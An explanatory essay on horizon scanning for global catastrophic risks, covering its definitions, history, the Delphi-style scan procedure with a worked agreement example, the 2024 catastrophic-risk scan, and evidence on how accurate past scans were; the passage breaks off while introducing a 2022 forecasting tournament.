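# Horizon scanning for catastrophic risks and its effect on policy and public concern

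## What horizon scanning for catastrophic risks is and what it is meant to achieve

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of threats or opportunities that few people have yet recognised. Scanners read scientific papers, patents, news and official reports, ask specialists what worries them, and narrow the results to a short list of developments that deserve attention soon. Governments run scans for technology, public health, the environment and national security. Researchers have also used the method to study the largest dangers, such as pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence, hoping that early warnings will lead governments to prepare in time. Governments may not act on a correct warning, so the accuracy of scans and their effect on policy need separate evidence.

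Horizon scanning has no settled meaning. Habegger (2009), in *Horizon Scanning in Government*, a study for the Swiss civil protection office, found two meanings in use. In the narrow sense, horizon scanning is a tool for gathering information about emerging issues. In the wide sense, it covers everything an organisation does to prepare for an uncertain future, which most specialists call foresight. Cuhls (2020), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, argues for keeping the two separate, since scanning comes at the start of forward-looking work and includes no debate or strategy building. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), from the British Government Office for Science, likewise lists scanning as one method within foresight. It takes its definition from a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day, who wanted the search to reach "beyond the Parliamentary term". The narrow sense is more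 useful because it leaves open what officials do with the issues that scanning identifies.

Scanners look for weak signals, which are early, incomplete pieces of information suggesting that a new issue may be emerging. A weak signal might be the first paper on an odd laboratory technique or a social media post about a sick animal. Most such items mean nothing. The Government Office for Science compares them to background noise that may turn out to be part of a pattern once someone connects it with other information.

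### Scanning and its neighbours

Horizon scanning looks for questions that nobody has thought to ask, whereas forecasting starts from a stated question, such as how many cases of a disease a country will record next year, and answers with a number or a probability. Scanning also differs from surveillance, in which people already know what they are watching for. An agency that counts influenza cases, for example, has already decided that influenza matters. In practice, scanning and surveillance overlap. Besides exploratory scanning, which looks for anything new, practitioners do "issue-centred" scanning, in which they follow an issue already on their list and collect signals that confirm or undermine it.

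In scenario planning, people write several contrasting stories about the future and test a policy against each. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire (2017), in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, propose combining this method with horizon scanning. Planners would write the scenarios and work out what early signs would appear if each were coming true, and scanners would then look for those signs.

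Risk assessment estimates the likelihood and the consequences of a hazard that someone has already defined. For the rarest catastrophes that estimate can be much weaker than it looks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument. Then:

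P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The expert reports P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. If, for illustration, this is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the theory, model or arithmetic is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand, then the possibility of a flawed argument adds one in a million to the total probability. That is about a thousand times the published figure, so a tiny published probability is a poor reason to leave a threat off a list. Ord and colleagues used the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Scanners usually ask experts for a more modest judgement than a probability, namely whether an issue is new, plausible and potentially serious enough to deserve a closer look.

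### Catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that could kill a large share of humanity or severely disrupt the systems it depends on. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future potential. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers commonly count as existential some catastrophes that leave people alive, such as a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting global dictatorship. The US Congress used a narrower definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, where existential risk means only human extinction. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) reproduces the Act's wording, and *Global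 Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses much the same wording.

None of these definitions specifies a number of deaths, so people can disagree about whether an actual event qualifies. Jehn and colleagues cautiously place COVID-19 near the threshold, describing it as one of the closest events to a global catastrophe in recent history.

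### From company planning to global catastrophes

Horizon scanning came out of business schools. In 1967 Francis Aguilar, a professor at Harvard Business School, published a book on what he called environmental scanning. He defined it, according to *Environmental Scanning* (2025), as managers gathering information about events outside the company to guide its future course. The "environment" meant markets, laws, technologies and competitors, and companies mostly scanned it for decisions they had to make soon.

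Igor Ansoff, a founder of the study of corporate strategy, introduced the concept of weak signals in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975). He began by noting that most of the firms surprised by the oil crisis of the 1970s had modern forecasting and planning systems. Commentators had blamed earlier corporate disasters on the lack of such systems. Ansoff cared less about better prediction than about an organisation's readiness to detect and respond to change. *Preparation not prediction* (2026), an article on his legacy, treats this emphasis as central to his work.

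Governments took up the idea around 2004. Britain had run a Foresight Programme for science and technology since 1994, and in December 2004 it opened a Horizon Scanning Centre within the programme, at a cost of about £1 million a year. The centre oversaw two standing scans that looked up to 50 years ahead. One covered science and technology, with contributions from more than 250 experts, and the other compiled existing scans from across public policy. Singapore's officials had written scenarios since the 1980s, but Habegger recounts that scenarios alone did not help them anticipate the attacks of September 2001, a plot against foreign embassies in Singapore discovered that December, or, most importantly, the SARS epidemic of 2003. The government therefore started a Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning system in July 2005, which looked only two to five years ahead and concentrated on national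 security.

Research on global catastrophes developed separately in the same decade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a 2008 volume he edited with Milan Ćirković popularized "global catastrophic risk". Jehn and colleagues count about 10 documents using these terms in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. By 2024, researchers in the field had produced a horizon scan of catastrophic risks they had underexplored.

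An early workshop to bring this research to officials was held in Oxford on 21 July 2008, straight after a conference on the same subject. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) lists speakers including an official from the environment ministry and John Tesh of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that plans for emergencies. The recommendations were that the government should fund more research on the most severe catastrophes that could happen in the next 10 to 50 years, plan for several striking at once, and assess such risks with structured methods such as prediction markets and the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous judgements over several rounds.

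The workshop spent much of the day on nuclear terrorism and climate change, which were already familiar threats, so it did little horizon scanning. Its purpose was to get warnings from the people who had them to the people who could act. One participant objected that the Secretariat planned only five years ahead, although some of the greatest risks might not appear for 15 years or more and preparation had to start immediately. Tesh replied that the unit was free to look further ahead, and that five years was enough to anticipate most of the common risks in good time. That is a fair defence for risks such as floods and fuel strikes, but it doesn't address the uncommon risks that the participant had raised.

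### The chain from warning to action

Scanning is meant to provide lead time. Habegger expects early detection to reduce surprise and give decision-makers more room for manoeuvre. He also sees a less tangible benefit in the contacts that officials and outside experts form while scanning together. Britain's environment department, Defra, similarly had both kinds of aim in *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025), a recent project meant to produce insights its executives could act on and to make its staff more used to thinking about the future.

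For a catastrophic threat, though, the benefit arrives only if five things happen in turn:

1. Someone spots the threat.
2. Experts agree that it is plausible.
3. Officials or the public pay attention.
4. Someone with authority takes a decision.
5. Someone carries the decision out.

A small case from Australia shows how horizon scanning can lead to a change in policy. The government there uses an online system that collects news and reports about animal and plant diseases, which registered users then sort. The system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus on a British farm that had bought used equipment from an affected oyster farm in France. Further searching revealed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment to other countries. The virus was already known, but this possible route of spread was new information. Australia then changed its rules to require decontamination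 of all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

The process could have failed at any step. The British farm might have kept quiet for fear of losing trade, leaving nothing online to find. The users might have marked the report as junk, as they do with other items. Officials, who can receive up to five briefings a week from the system, might have left this one unread, or read it and decided that the new rule would cost importers too much. Inspectors might have let the crates through despite the rule. Even if each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would succeed only about a third of the time.

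Horizon scanning is harder for global catastrophes, and the difficulty begins with deciding what counts as a weak signal. Rowe and colleagues describe this judgement as highly subjective, and people readily see patterns that are not there. In *The cultural contradictions of managing change* (2006), Wendy Schultz identified a conflict between horizon scanning and the norms of government. Officials have learned to demand solid evidence before acting, but in horizon scanning they must consider issues precisely because the evidence is still thin. She suggested clearer rules for choosing sources and checking what scanners find. These may make a scan more credible, but they cannot supply data that do not yet exist.

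Horizon scanning can also turn up more threats than any minister can attend to. The largest list of possible threats cited in *A list of lists of large catastrophes*, an online survey of such exercises, drew on 1,714 documents and interviews with 54 experts. Rowe and colleagues note that scanners also tend to sit low in an organisation's hierarchy and may not know what worries the people at the top. At the Oxford workshop, the economist Robin Hanson observed that many authorities knew how a catastrophe could spread through a society and destroy trust in its institutions, but seldom warned the public about this. He added that a government can prepare for an ordinary emergency by preparing its emergency services, but a catastrophe requires it to mobilise a much larger part of the population.

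### Why the effect is hard to measure

If no used equipment ever carries the oyster virus into Australia, the new rule may have stopped it, or there may never have been an infected crate on its way. Nobody can tell which, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. The same difficulty affects every claim that a scan prevented a disaster, and it is greater for rarer events. A government that prepares for a once-in-a-century pandemic may wait decades before it learns anything about its preparations.

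It also makes success hard to tell from error. When a threat is real and nobody acts in time, a disaster follows, and then an inquiry. Otherwise there may be little to see. A catastrophe averted by precautions looks much like a false alarm, in which the threat would not have materialised even without a response. Scientists can tell the two apart only where they can measure the danger itself and track it as people respond.

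Even when policy changes after a warning, it is uncertain how much the scan contributed. Officials also draw on advisers, lobbyists, foreign governments, newspapers and their own experience, and seldom record which of these influenced them. Habegger reports that the British Foresight Programme was widely thought effective in influencing policy, and that it began a project only with a sponsoring minister and the support of the relevant stakeholders. This is a sensible way to get reports read, but it favours subjects on which ministers were already inclined to act, so a high rate of uptake would overstate what the scanning had added.

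Famous cases are also misleading because people choose them for how they ended. Anyone who studies only ignored warnings that came true will conclude that scanners are usually right and that governments usually ignore them, and will miss the warnings that governments had good reason to ignore. A collection of success stories is biased in the other direction. To get a fair sample, researchers would start with all the warnings that a group issued at a given date, before anyone knew the outcomes, and follow every one.

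Some researchers go back to old scans and score each item on what became of it. This comes close to that design, and it tests whether scans spot threats and whether expert agreement is sound. Research on agenda-setting (how an issue comes to receive serious attention from officials, media or the public) addresses attention and decision, as do data on how voters reward governments for preparing. Experiments can give information to some officials or citizens and withhold it from others, which provides the comparison group that history lacks, although nobody can run one on an actual catastrophe. Audits of foresight units and of risk registers, which are governments' lists of serious risks, help show whether a warning led to a decision and whether anyone carried it out. Only case histories follow a single threat through all five links, but they are also the evidence most exposed to selection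 by outcome.

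## How a scan is carried out, from long list to short list

The best-documented procedure for horizon scanning comes from conservation science. In 2008 the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to search for new threats and opportunities in conservation, and his group went on to publish a list of 15 issues every year. Other researchers have applied the procedure to bioengineering and described in detail how they did so in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020).

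### The steps

The organisers first set the scope by deciding what they want to know, which field to search, how far ahead to look and whom to invite. A trial run of the US Forest Service's scan for emerging issues showed that "natural resources and the environment" was too broad a subject, so the scanners narrowed it to forests. Scope can determine what ends up on the list. Wintle and colleagues' panel voted brain–machine interfaces off its final list because they fell outside "biological engineering". Three years later Kemp and colleagues used a wider definition, and electronic probes that mimic neurons made their final 20.

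About 25 people usually take part. Over several weeks or months, they read papers, reports and websites and ask colleagues what is new. Each then submits short summaries of two to five issues. The issues need to be similar in breadth, because a broad topic tends to outscore a specific one. Wintle and colleagues therefore showed their participants one subject at five levels of detail, from all research that people could use for both good and harm to a single symposium on whether to pause one kind of that research. The team wanted issues in the middle of that range, such as changes in the regulation of experiments that give a pathogen new abilities.

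A facilitator merges duplicates, removes the proposers' names and sends the long list to everyone. Participants privately score each issue, on a scale up to 1,000, for its "suitability", which combines novelty (few people know of the issue), plausibility (it could really happen) and impact (it would matter a great deal if it did). They also note whether they had heard of the issue before. Kemp and colleagues considered asking for three separate scores but decided that the extra work would bring little benefit. As a result, readers cannot tell from a low score whether the scorer found the issue far-fetched, trivial or already well known.

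People use such scales differently, so the organisers convert the scores to Z scores. They subtract each person's average from that person's scores and divide the results by the person's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. An expert who gives three issues 900, 800 and 700 then counts the same as one who gives them 300, 200 and 100. In both bioengineering scans, about half the issues remained after this round: 34 of 70 in the first and 41 of 83 in the second. Wintle and colleagues also let participants keep issues that were about to be dropped, and participants kept two.

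Two or three people then cross-examine each surviving issue. They did not propose it and generally do not specialise in it, because outsiders may have fewer preconceptions and the specialists will contribute what they know at the workshop anyway. Kemp and colleagues called these investigators "cynics". At their workshop, participants discussed each issue for about ten minutes, and the proposer had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken. The chair did not seek consensus. Participants then scored the issues again in private, and the top 20 became the final list. Most scans keep between 10% and 30% of the issues submitted, partly because a busy official may read only 15 to 20 half-page summaries.

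The second scoring can produce a very different ranking from the first. In the 2020 scan, 11 of the final 20 issues had started outside the top 20, as had four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues conclude that the discussion changed people's minds. It probably did, but 38 people scored in the first round and only 25 came to the workshop, so some of the movement may reflect who was absent. The new ranking is also not necessarily better. Kemp and colleagues cite research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, but a score for "suitability", unlike a forecast, can't be checked against an outcome.

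### Measuring agreement, with an example

An average score can hide sharp disagreement. Researchers often measure agreement with Kendall's W, which compares how several people rank the same items. Suppose m experts rank n issues. Add up the ranks that each issue receives, take the difference between each total and the average total, square the differences and add them to get S. Then, if no expert gives tied ranks:

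W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if all the experts give the same ranking, and 0 if every issue gets the same total rank.

In this invented example, five experts score four issues twice, and the final list has room for two issues. The table gives only the ranks that their scores imply, with 1 for the most suitable issue, and keeps the experts in the same order each time.

| Issue | Experts who had heard of it | First ranks | Total | Second ranks | Total |
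|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 5 of 5 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 7 | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 8 |
| One program running most grain ports | 1 of 5 | 4, 4, 3, 3, 4 | 18 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 9 |
| Drug-resistant crop fungus that infects people | 2 of 5 | 3, 2, 4, 4, 1 | 14 | 3, 3, 4, 3, 1 | 14 |
| Private attempt to cool the planet | 3 of 5 | 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 | 11 | 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 19 |

After the first round, influenza and the cooling scheme lead. At the workshop, one investigator reports that the ports could not load ships by hand if the port software failed. Another reports that no private company owns aircraft suitable for the cooling scheme or could get them soon. In the second round, the port software rises to second place, just behind influenza, and the cooling scheme drops to last. The organisers then apply a novelty filter, which removes any issue that everyone had already heard of, including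 influenza. The final list consists of the port software and the fungus, neither of which was in the top two after the first round.

The average total is 12.5 in both rounds. In the first, S is 65 and W is 12 × 65 / (25 × 60), or 0.52. In the second, S is 77 and W rises to about 0.62. The experts still disagree about the fungus, which the third expert ranks last both times and the fifth ranks first. Its support did not increase between rounds, but it still makes the final list.

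Wintle and colleagues found a Kendall's W of only 0.150 in their first round. They call this agreement substantial. It is highly statistically significant, but that means only that random scoring would hardly ever produce so much agreement. They compared 210 pairs of participants, which implies 21 scorers. With that many, a W of 0.150 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.11 between two people's rankings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Averaging many weakly related opinions can still produce useful information, but an issue's exact place, especially near the cut-off, may depend on who took part. Both bioengineering groups sensibly chose not to publish their final 20 issues in rank order.

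### The scan of global catastrophic risks

Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute and Sutherland led the main horizon scan for global catastrophes. Their panel worked in 2024, and *One Earth* published the results in November 2026. *What could go wrong?* (Jehn, 2025) gives a participant's account. The organisers asked 32 scientists for global issues they thought were "flying under the radar", received 96, and reduced these to the 15 that the majority considered most important.

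Cremades (2026), one of the published paper's 30 authors, puts its threshold for a global catastrophic risk at roughly the death of a quarter of humanity, or severe disruption of systems such as food, energy or governance. The panel looked for emerging or neglected contributors to such risks, so an issue did not have to be a catastrophe in itself. In order of rank, it chose:

1. AI in nuclear weapons systems
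2. states' declining capacity to govern
3. cascading failures in the global food system
4. displacement of people by climate change
5. the uncertain future of the ocean as a store of carbon
6. a declining ability of societies to work out what is true
7. surveillance states with much stronger technology
8. AI in bioengineering arms races
9. the "collapse of the truth" through AI
10. collisions between objects in Earth's orbit
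11. the collapse of trade networks after the loss of key hubs
12. political radicalisation driven by ecological damage
13. large-scale heat stress
14. autonomous weapons without adequate oversight
15. "termination shock", the rapid warming that would follow if people began to cool the planet artificially and then suddenly stopped

Some of these could lead fairly directly to catastrophe. AI in nuclear command could cause an accidental launch by leaving people less time to decide and giving hackers new ways in. Others matter mainly because they make different disasters worse. For example, a heavily indebted and distrusted government may be unable to feed people after a crop failure. By Cremades's count, five of the 15 issues centre on AI and six on climate change, and nearly all depend on whether institutions can respond. He argues that governments should work on shared causes, such as weak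 states and fragile food supplies, because if they deal with threats one at a time, they will keep facing new ones with the same causes.

That is a reasonable case for broad preparation, but it does not fit well with the usual rules of horizon scanning. Wintle and colleagues dropped "adaptive governance" as too broad to stand alone, and "state capacity deficits", the panel's second choice, is at least as broad. The sixth and ninth issues overlap so much that a strict facilitator might have merged them. Cremades notes that several items have since made the news, including record heat, wider surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons in war. This is weak evidence of foresight, because all three trends were already visible in 2024.

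### Why lists of catastrophes differ

The *One Earth* list omits asteroids and supervolcanoes, although both are standard entries elsewhere. Jehn describes a 2023 review in which Rumtin Sepasspour identified the eight global catastrophic risks mentioned most often in 31 books and 7 reports. They were AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. Such a count favours widely discussed dangers, while a horizon scan gives them lower scores because they are familiar. Reading the *One Earth* list as a ranking of the greatest dangers would therefore wrongly suggest that space debris worries experts more than a natural pandemic. Wintle and colleagues give the same warning about their own list, which leaves out some extreme risks because specialists already discussed them widely.

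In hazard screening, researchers start from a catalogue. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) published such a study in 2023. According to Jehn, its researchers took 302 hazards from an existing set of hazard profiles and used a literature review, expert surveys and consultations to find those that could escalate into a global catastrophe. They ended with ten:

- volcanic aerosols
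- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation agents
- disruption of infrastructure
- hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

Screening makes people consider hazards that might not otherwise occur to them, which may be why algal blooms were selected. But it can only select hazards that are in the catalogue. The UNDRR researchers dealt with AI and climate change separately, as forces that could drive or worsen many hazards.

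Opinion surveys measure what worries people at the time. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), 18% of respondents chose "geoeconomic confrontation", in which states use trade and finance as weapons, as the leading risk for 2026, and 14% chose armed conflict between states. Rankings also depend on the time frame. *Extreme weather events take the top spot on global risks in 2036*, a news article on the same survey, reports that extreme weather ranked fourth over two years and first over ten. Most of these risks could be serious without killing anywhere near a quarter of humanity. Surveys can include far more people than a workshop (Jehn puts the Forum's 2025 sample at 900), but respondents do not challenge one another's answers. Answers also change with events, and the results of the United Nations' own risk surveys have shifted from one edition to the next.

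Some lists come from a few invited authors. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions and near-Earth asteroids. Each author writes about a field they know well, which suits a report meant to explain known risks and recommend policy.

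An exercise that uses the Delphi method isn't necessarily a horizon scan. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks by probability, severity and other measures. The organisers had set the list of risks beforehand. They tested the questionnaire on six experts who thought aloud as they filled it in, and they separately asked participants which three risks worried them most up to 2030. This is a good way to decide which known risks deserve attention first, but it isn't designed to discover new ones.

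### Automated scanning

Software can do much of the reading. The Australian system that picked up the oyster virus searches for the names of particular diseases and for general words such as "outbreak" or "dead". It keeps reports that users mark as junk to train its filters. Singapore's analysts have used software to sort texts by the feelings they express. Other programs look for signs that a technology is catching on, such as researchers starting to use an acronym for it.

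Scanners who rely on keywords must already have some idea of what they are looking for, which is a serious handicap when searching for the unexpected. The large language models of 2025 and 2026 ease this problem because they can sort reports by meaning, in many languages, and summarise those that match a loose description such as "an unexplained die-off of animals". This makes it practical to cover far more material in the first stage of a scan. The models could also look for evidence against an issue before the workshop.

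Language models can't read material that isn't online, or that is held in private company files and classified reports. A model can also write a persuasive summary of a threat that does not exist, and a panel that receives 1,000 model-written summaries will have less time for each. If every scanning team used the same few models, they might all overlook the same things. People therefore still need to check the original sources and make the final choice.

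### Familiar issues and narrow panels

Even when organisers ask for novelty, experts tend to favour issues that are important and well known. To correct for this, Kemp and colleagues secretly asked two participants to act as "devil's advocates" and propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Six of the nine issues that the first pair proposed reached the short list, and four reached the final 20, a far higher rate than for other participants' issues.

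The final list was hardly more novel than the short list. On average, 70.5% of participants had heard of each issue on the short list, and 69% had heard of each issue on the final list. But the participants were specialists, and an issue that most bioengineers have heard of may still be new to officials in a health ministry. The *One Earth* panel could make a similar argument about heat stress or government debt, which are familiar as social problems but perhaps less familiar as contributors to a global catastrophe. These arguments would be stronger if organisers also asked the officials meant to use the list which issues they had heard of.

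The preference for plausible issues may be more harmful. Wintle and colleagues left out some issues, such as xenobiology (the engineering of organisms with unfamiliar chemistry), as too improbable, difficult or far off. They acknowledge that such issues can be good subjects for a scan and suggest a separate exercise for them. That exercise is essential for catastrophic risks, because a small chance of an enormous loss can deserve more attention than a likely but modest one.

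A second objection concerns who chooses the issues. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the most influential approach to existential risk rested on an unrepresentative moral outlook and poor definitions. They called for a more diverse field and more democratic policy recommendations. Horizon scanning is open to the same criticism. Anonymous scoring stops a famous professor from dominating the vote, but it still leaves out the views of people who weren't invited. Scores for "impact" also depend partly on moral judgement. People who care most about human survival could score a surveillance state very differently from those who care most about political freedom.

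Both critics have also used the method themselves. Kemp had already led the 2020 bioengineering scan, and both co-wrote the scan of global catastrophic risks, whose contributors come from four continents. The 2020 panel was broader than its predecessor, whose members came only from Britain and the United States. Still, six people recruited the panel, most participants came from rich countries, and industry, local communities and policymakers had too few places. The participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia missed the workshop, so they had no say in the final scoring.

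Organisers can invite suggestions from the public and let a wider group decide which of the listed issues deserve money. Neither step shows how much a list depends on its panel. The two bioengineering lists differed substantially, but half the participants, the definition of the field and the science had changed between them, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the change in participants. Organisers could test this by giving two separately recruited panels the same instructions at the same time and counting the issues that both chose.

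## How often past scans and forecasts were right

Two panels can agree and both be wrong. Few people have checked what became of the issues in old scans. The best attempts come from conservation, invasive species and health technology, where it becomes clear within a decade whether many developments will matter.

### The conservation scan of 2009

William Sutherland's group made the first of its annual conservation scans in 2009. The 15 issues it identified ranged from laboratory-grown meat and tiny plastic fragments in seawater to the possibility that melting ice sheets would set off volcanoes. After the tenth scan, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reassessed all 15 in *Ten years on*. They briefly reviewed each issue, counted the scientific papers and news articles that mentioned it before and after 2009, and used a Delphi-style method to score how far its importance had changed.

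The reviewers judged that five of the 15 issues had attracted widespread attention and had widespread effects, including microplastics, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

The scan therefore did well on a third of its issues, or on nearly three-quarters if moderate effects count. Even the lower figure is respectable for a panel looking for plausible developments that few people knew about. The exercise is also cheap, as the organisers put their total budget at £9,000 a year in *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), a post on The Applied Ecologist's Blog. They say the most successful issues are often specific ones, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic. Specific issues are also easier to score later. Biologists can map where lionfish live, but people could disagree about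 whether "state capacity deficits", an issue from the 2024 scan of global catastrophic risks, had emerged.

The panel also identified some issues early. For *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* (2010), Sutherland, Allison and colleagues asked representatives of 12 conservation organisations based in Britain whether they had heard of each issue. Of those who answered, 77% had not heard of microplastics, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of collecting environmental data by phone. The sample was tiny. The percentages fit 13 answers rather than 12, so 77% probably means ten people. But most of them were senior scientists or managers, and if they had not heard of microplastics, most officials probably had not either. Kemp and colleagues say the annual scans identified microplastics and synthetic meat about six years before either caught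 the public's attention.

Hearing about an issue did not make the organisations want to work on it. None planned to work on synthetic meat, and a quarter planned to work on microplastics, the same share as already did. 92% planned to work on moving species to new areas as the climate changes, an issue nearly all the representatives already knew about. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2018, awareness and involvement had risen for most of the issues.

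The evidence doesn't show that the scan caused that rise. The panel found microplastics in research that other scientists were already doing and would have continued without the panel. The survey of organisations is even weaker evidence, because the researchers had told those organisations about all 15 issues in 2010. It is also hard to credit a scan in a later case. In January 2018 the European Parliament voted to ban fishing with electric currents, a practice that an earlier scan had listed. *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019* notes that such a quick vote may mean that researchers and politicians already knew about the practice. It also notes that the fishing went on much as before.

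Putting a question on a priority list does not guarantee that it will get attention. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018) followed up a list of research questions that conservation scientists had drawn up in 2008. Jucker's team used a questionnaire to rate how much each answer would matter and counted the review papers on each question to measure research effort. Several questions that rated highly, including some on freshwater ecosystems, had few reviews.

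The largest gap in Sutherland and colleagues' ten-year review is that it covered only the 15 issues on the 2009 list, so it could identify false alarms but not issues the panel had missed. To count omissions, researchers would need to ask people who had never seen the list to write down what became important in conservation over the next decade, then check how many of those issues were on it. It would also help to score the issues that the panel considered and rejected. If those emerged as often as the final 15, the workshop and the second vote did not improve the selection. The reviewers should preferably be outsiders, since Sutherland and at least one co-author of the review had worked on the original scan.

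### Invasive species and health technology

Scans for invasive species are easier to check, because people can record whether a species has arrived. In 2013 experts considered 591 non-native species that were not established in Great Britain and listed 92 that could arrive, settle and harm wildlife within ten years. Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*, found that 31 of the 92 had arrived by the end of 2022, including 12 of the top 20.

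The experts' scores helped predict which species would arrive. They had rated each species' likelihood of arrival from 1 to 5. Of the 46 species with the top score, 22 arrived, compared with nine of the other 46. The arrival rate also varied by type of animal. Seven of the nine land invertebrates on the list arrived, but only two of the 18 freshwater invertebrates did.

Two facts about a species helped to predict its arrival: whether it had reached Britain before, and how many nearby countries already had it. A simple rule using those facts might have replaced much of the experts' work. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of futures methods for biological invasions, argues that listing known species isn't horizon scanning, because scanning should identify new issues arising from political, economic or technological change. The objection is fair, since the British result shows only that experts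 can rank threats that someone has already described, which is easier than discovering them.

Some of the apparent errors may also be successes. The British authorities used the list to plan surveillance and rapid responses, which may have kept a few species out. People also eradicated three of the 31 species that did arrive, including the Asian longhorn beetle.

Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre predicted which new health technologies would have a significant impact. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) checked those predictions against expert opinion three to five years later. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that experts later judged significant and missed the other 29%. Only 14% of the technologies it flagged proved significant. Of those it dismissed, 98% proved unimportant.

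The last figure is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that only about 6% of all the technologies mattered, so a centre that dismissed every one would have been right 94% of the time. The number that mattered was also very small, so the margin of error on the 71% is wide, from 36% to 92%. The study could only count a miss when the centre had assessed a technology and underrated it, so the figures leave out any technologies the centre never noticed.

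Simpson and colleagues add that an early warning may reduce the impact it predicts, because early warning systems exist largely to help health services control how new technologies spread. For catastrophes, one real threat in every seven warnings would be an excellent rate if each warning led only to a closer look, but less attractive if each led to an expensive or harmful response.

Less strict checks suggest that scans and forecasts were right more often. Kemp and colleagues point to developments in several issues from the 2017 bioengineering scan. For example, a Chinese researcher announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes, and many of the COVID-19 vaccines then in testing came from "platform technologies", which the scan had listed as a way to respond to new pandemics. But Kemp and colleagues did not score all 20 issues in the scan. They also cite a long-term Delphi study in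 health that was accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

### Why rare catastrophes cannot be scored this way

All of these checks rely on a fair number of the listed things happening. Even if a list of global catastrophic risks were perfect, probably none of the catastrophes would have happened by the time it was checked.

Suppose that a panel lists 15 threats, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade, and that the threats are independent of one another. The chance that none of them does so is 0.99 multiplied by itself 15 times:

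0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86, or 86%

Now suppose the panel has exaggerated tenfold, and the true chance is 0.1% for each threat:

0.999¹⁵ ≈ 0.985, or 98.5%

A decade without a catastrophe is likely under both estimates, so it does little to show which is right. Someone who initially found them equally credible should give the lower one a probability of about 53% after such a decade. It would take roughly 17 such decades in a row to favour the lower estimate by ten to one, and the risks would change over those 170 years.

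A single catastrophe would be much more informative, favouring the higher estimate by about nine to one. But the scan was supposed to help prevent that catastrophe, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compare the estimates.

Forecasts of catastrophes are harder to check because the threats are not independent. A war, for example, can disrupt food supplies and weaken governments at the same time. If catastrophes tend to occur together, more decades will pass without one, even if each individual risk stays the same. A quiet decade is then even weaker evidence about whether the forecasts were right. Pandemics are a partial exception, since smaller outbreaks are frequent enough to test some of the warnings that experts gave before 2020.

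Researchers can still check whether the predicted steps towards a catastrophe have happened. In 2034, for instance, they could return to the 2024 scan of global catastrophic risks and check whether more states had put AI into their nuclear command systems, or whether the loss of a trading hub had stopped grain shipments. This would test whether the panel had spotted real developments early, but not its belief that those developments make a global catastrophe more likely, which is why it listed them.

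### Forecasting as a partial substitute

Researchers can score forecasters across many events. If a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 10% chance, about ten should happen. If people who score well also judged catastrophic risks better, past scores would be a way to decide whose warnings to believe.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was partly a test of this idea. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), it brought together specialists in the relevant dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century.

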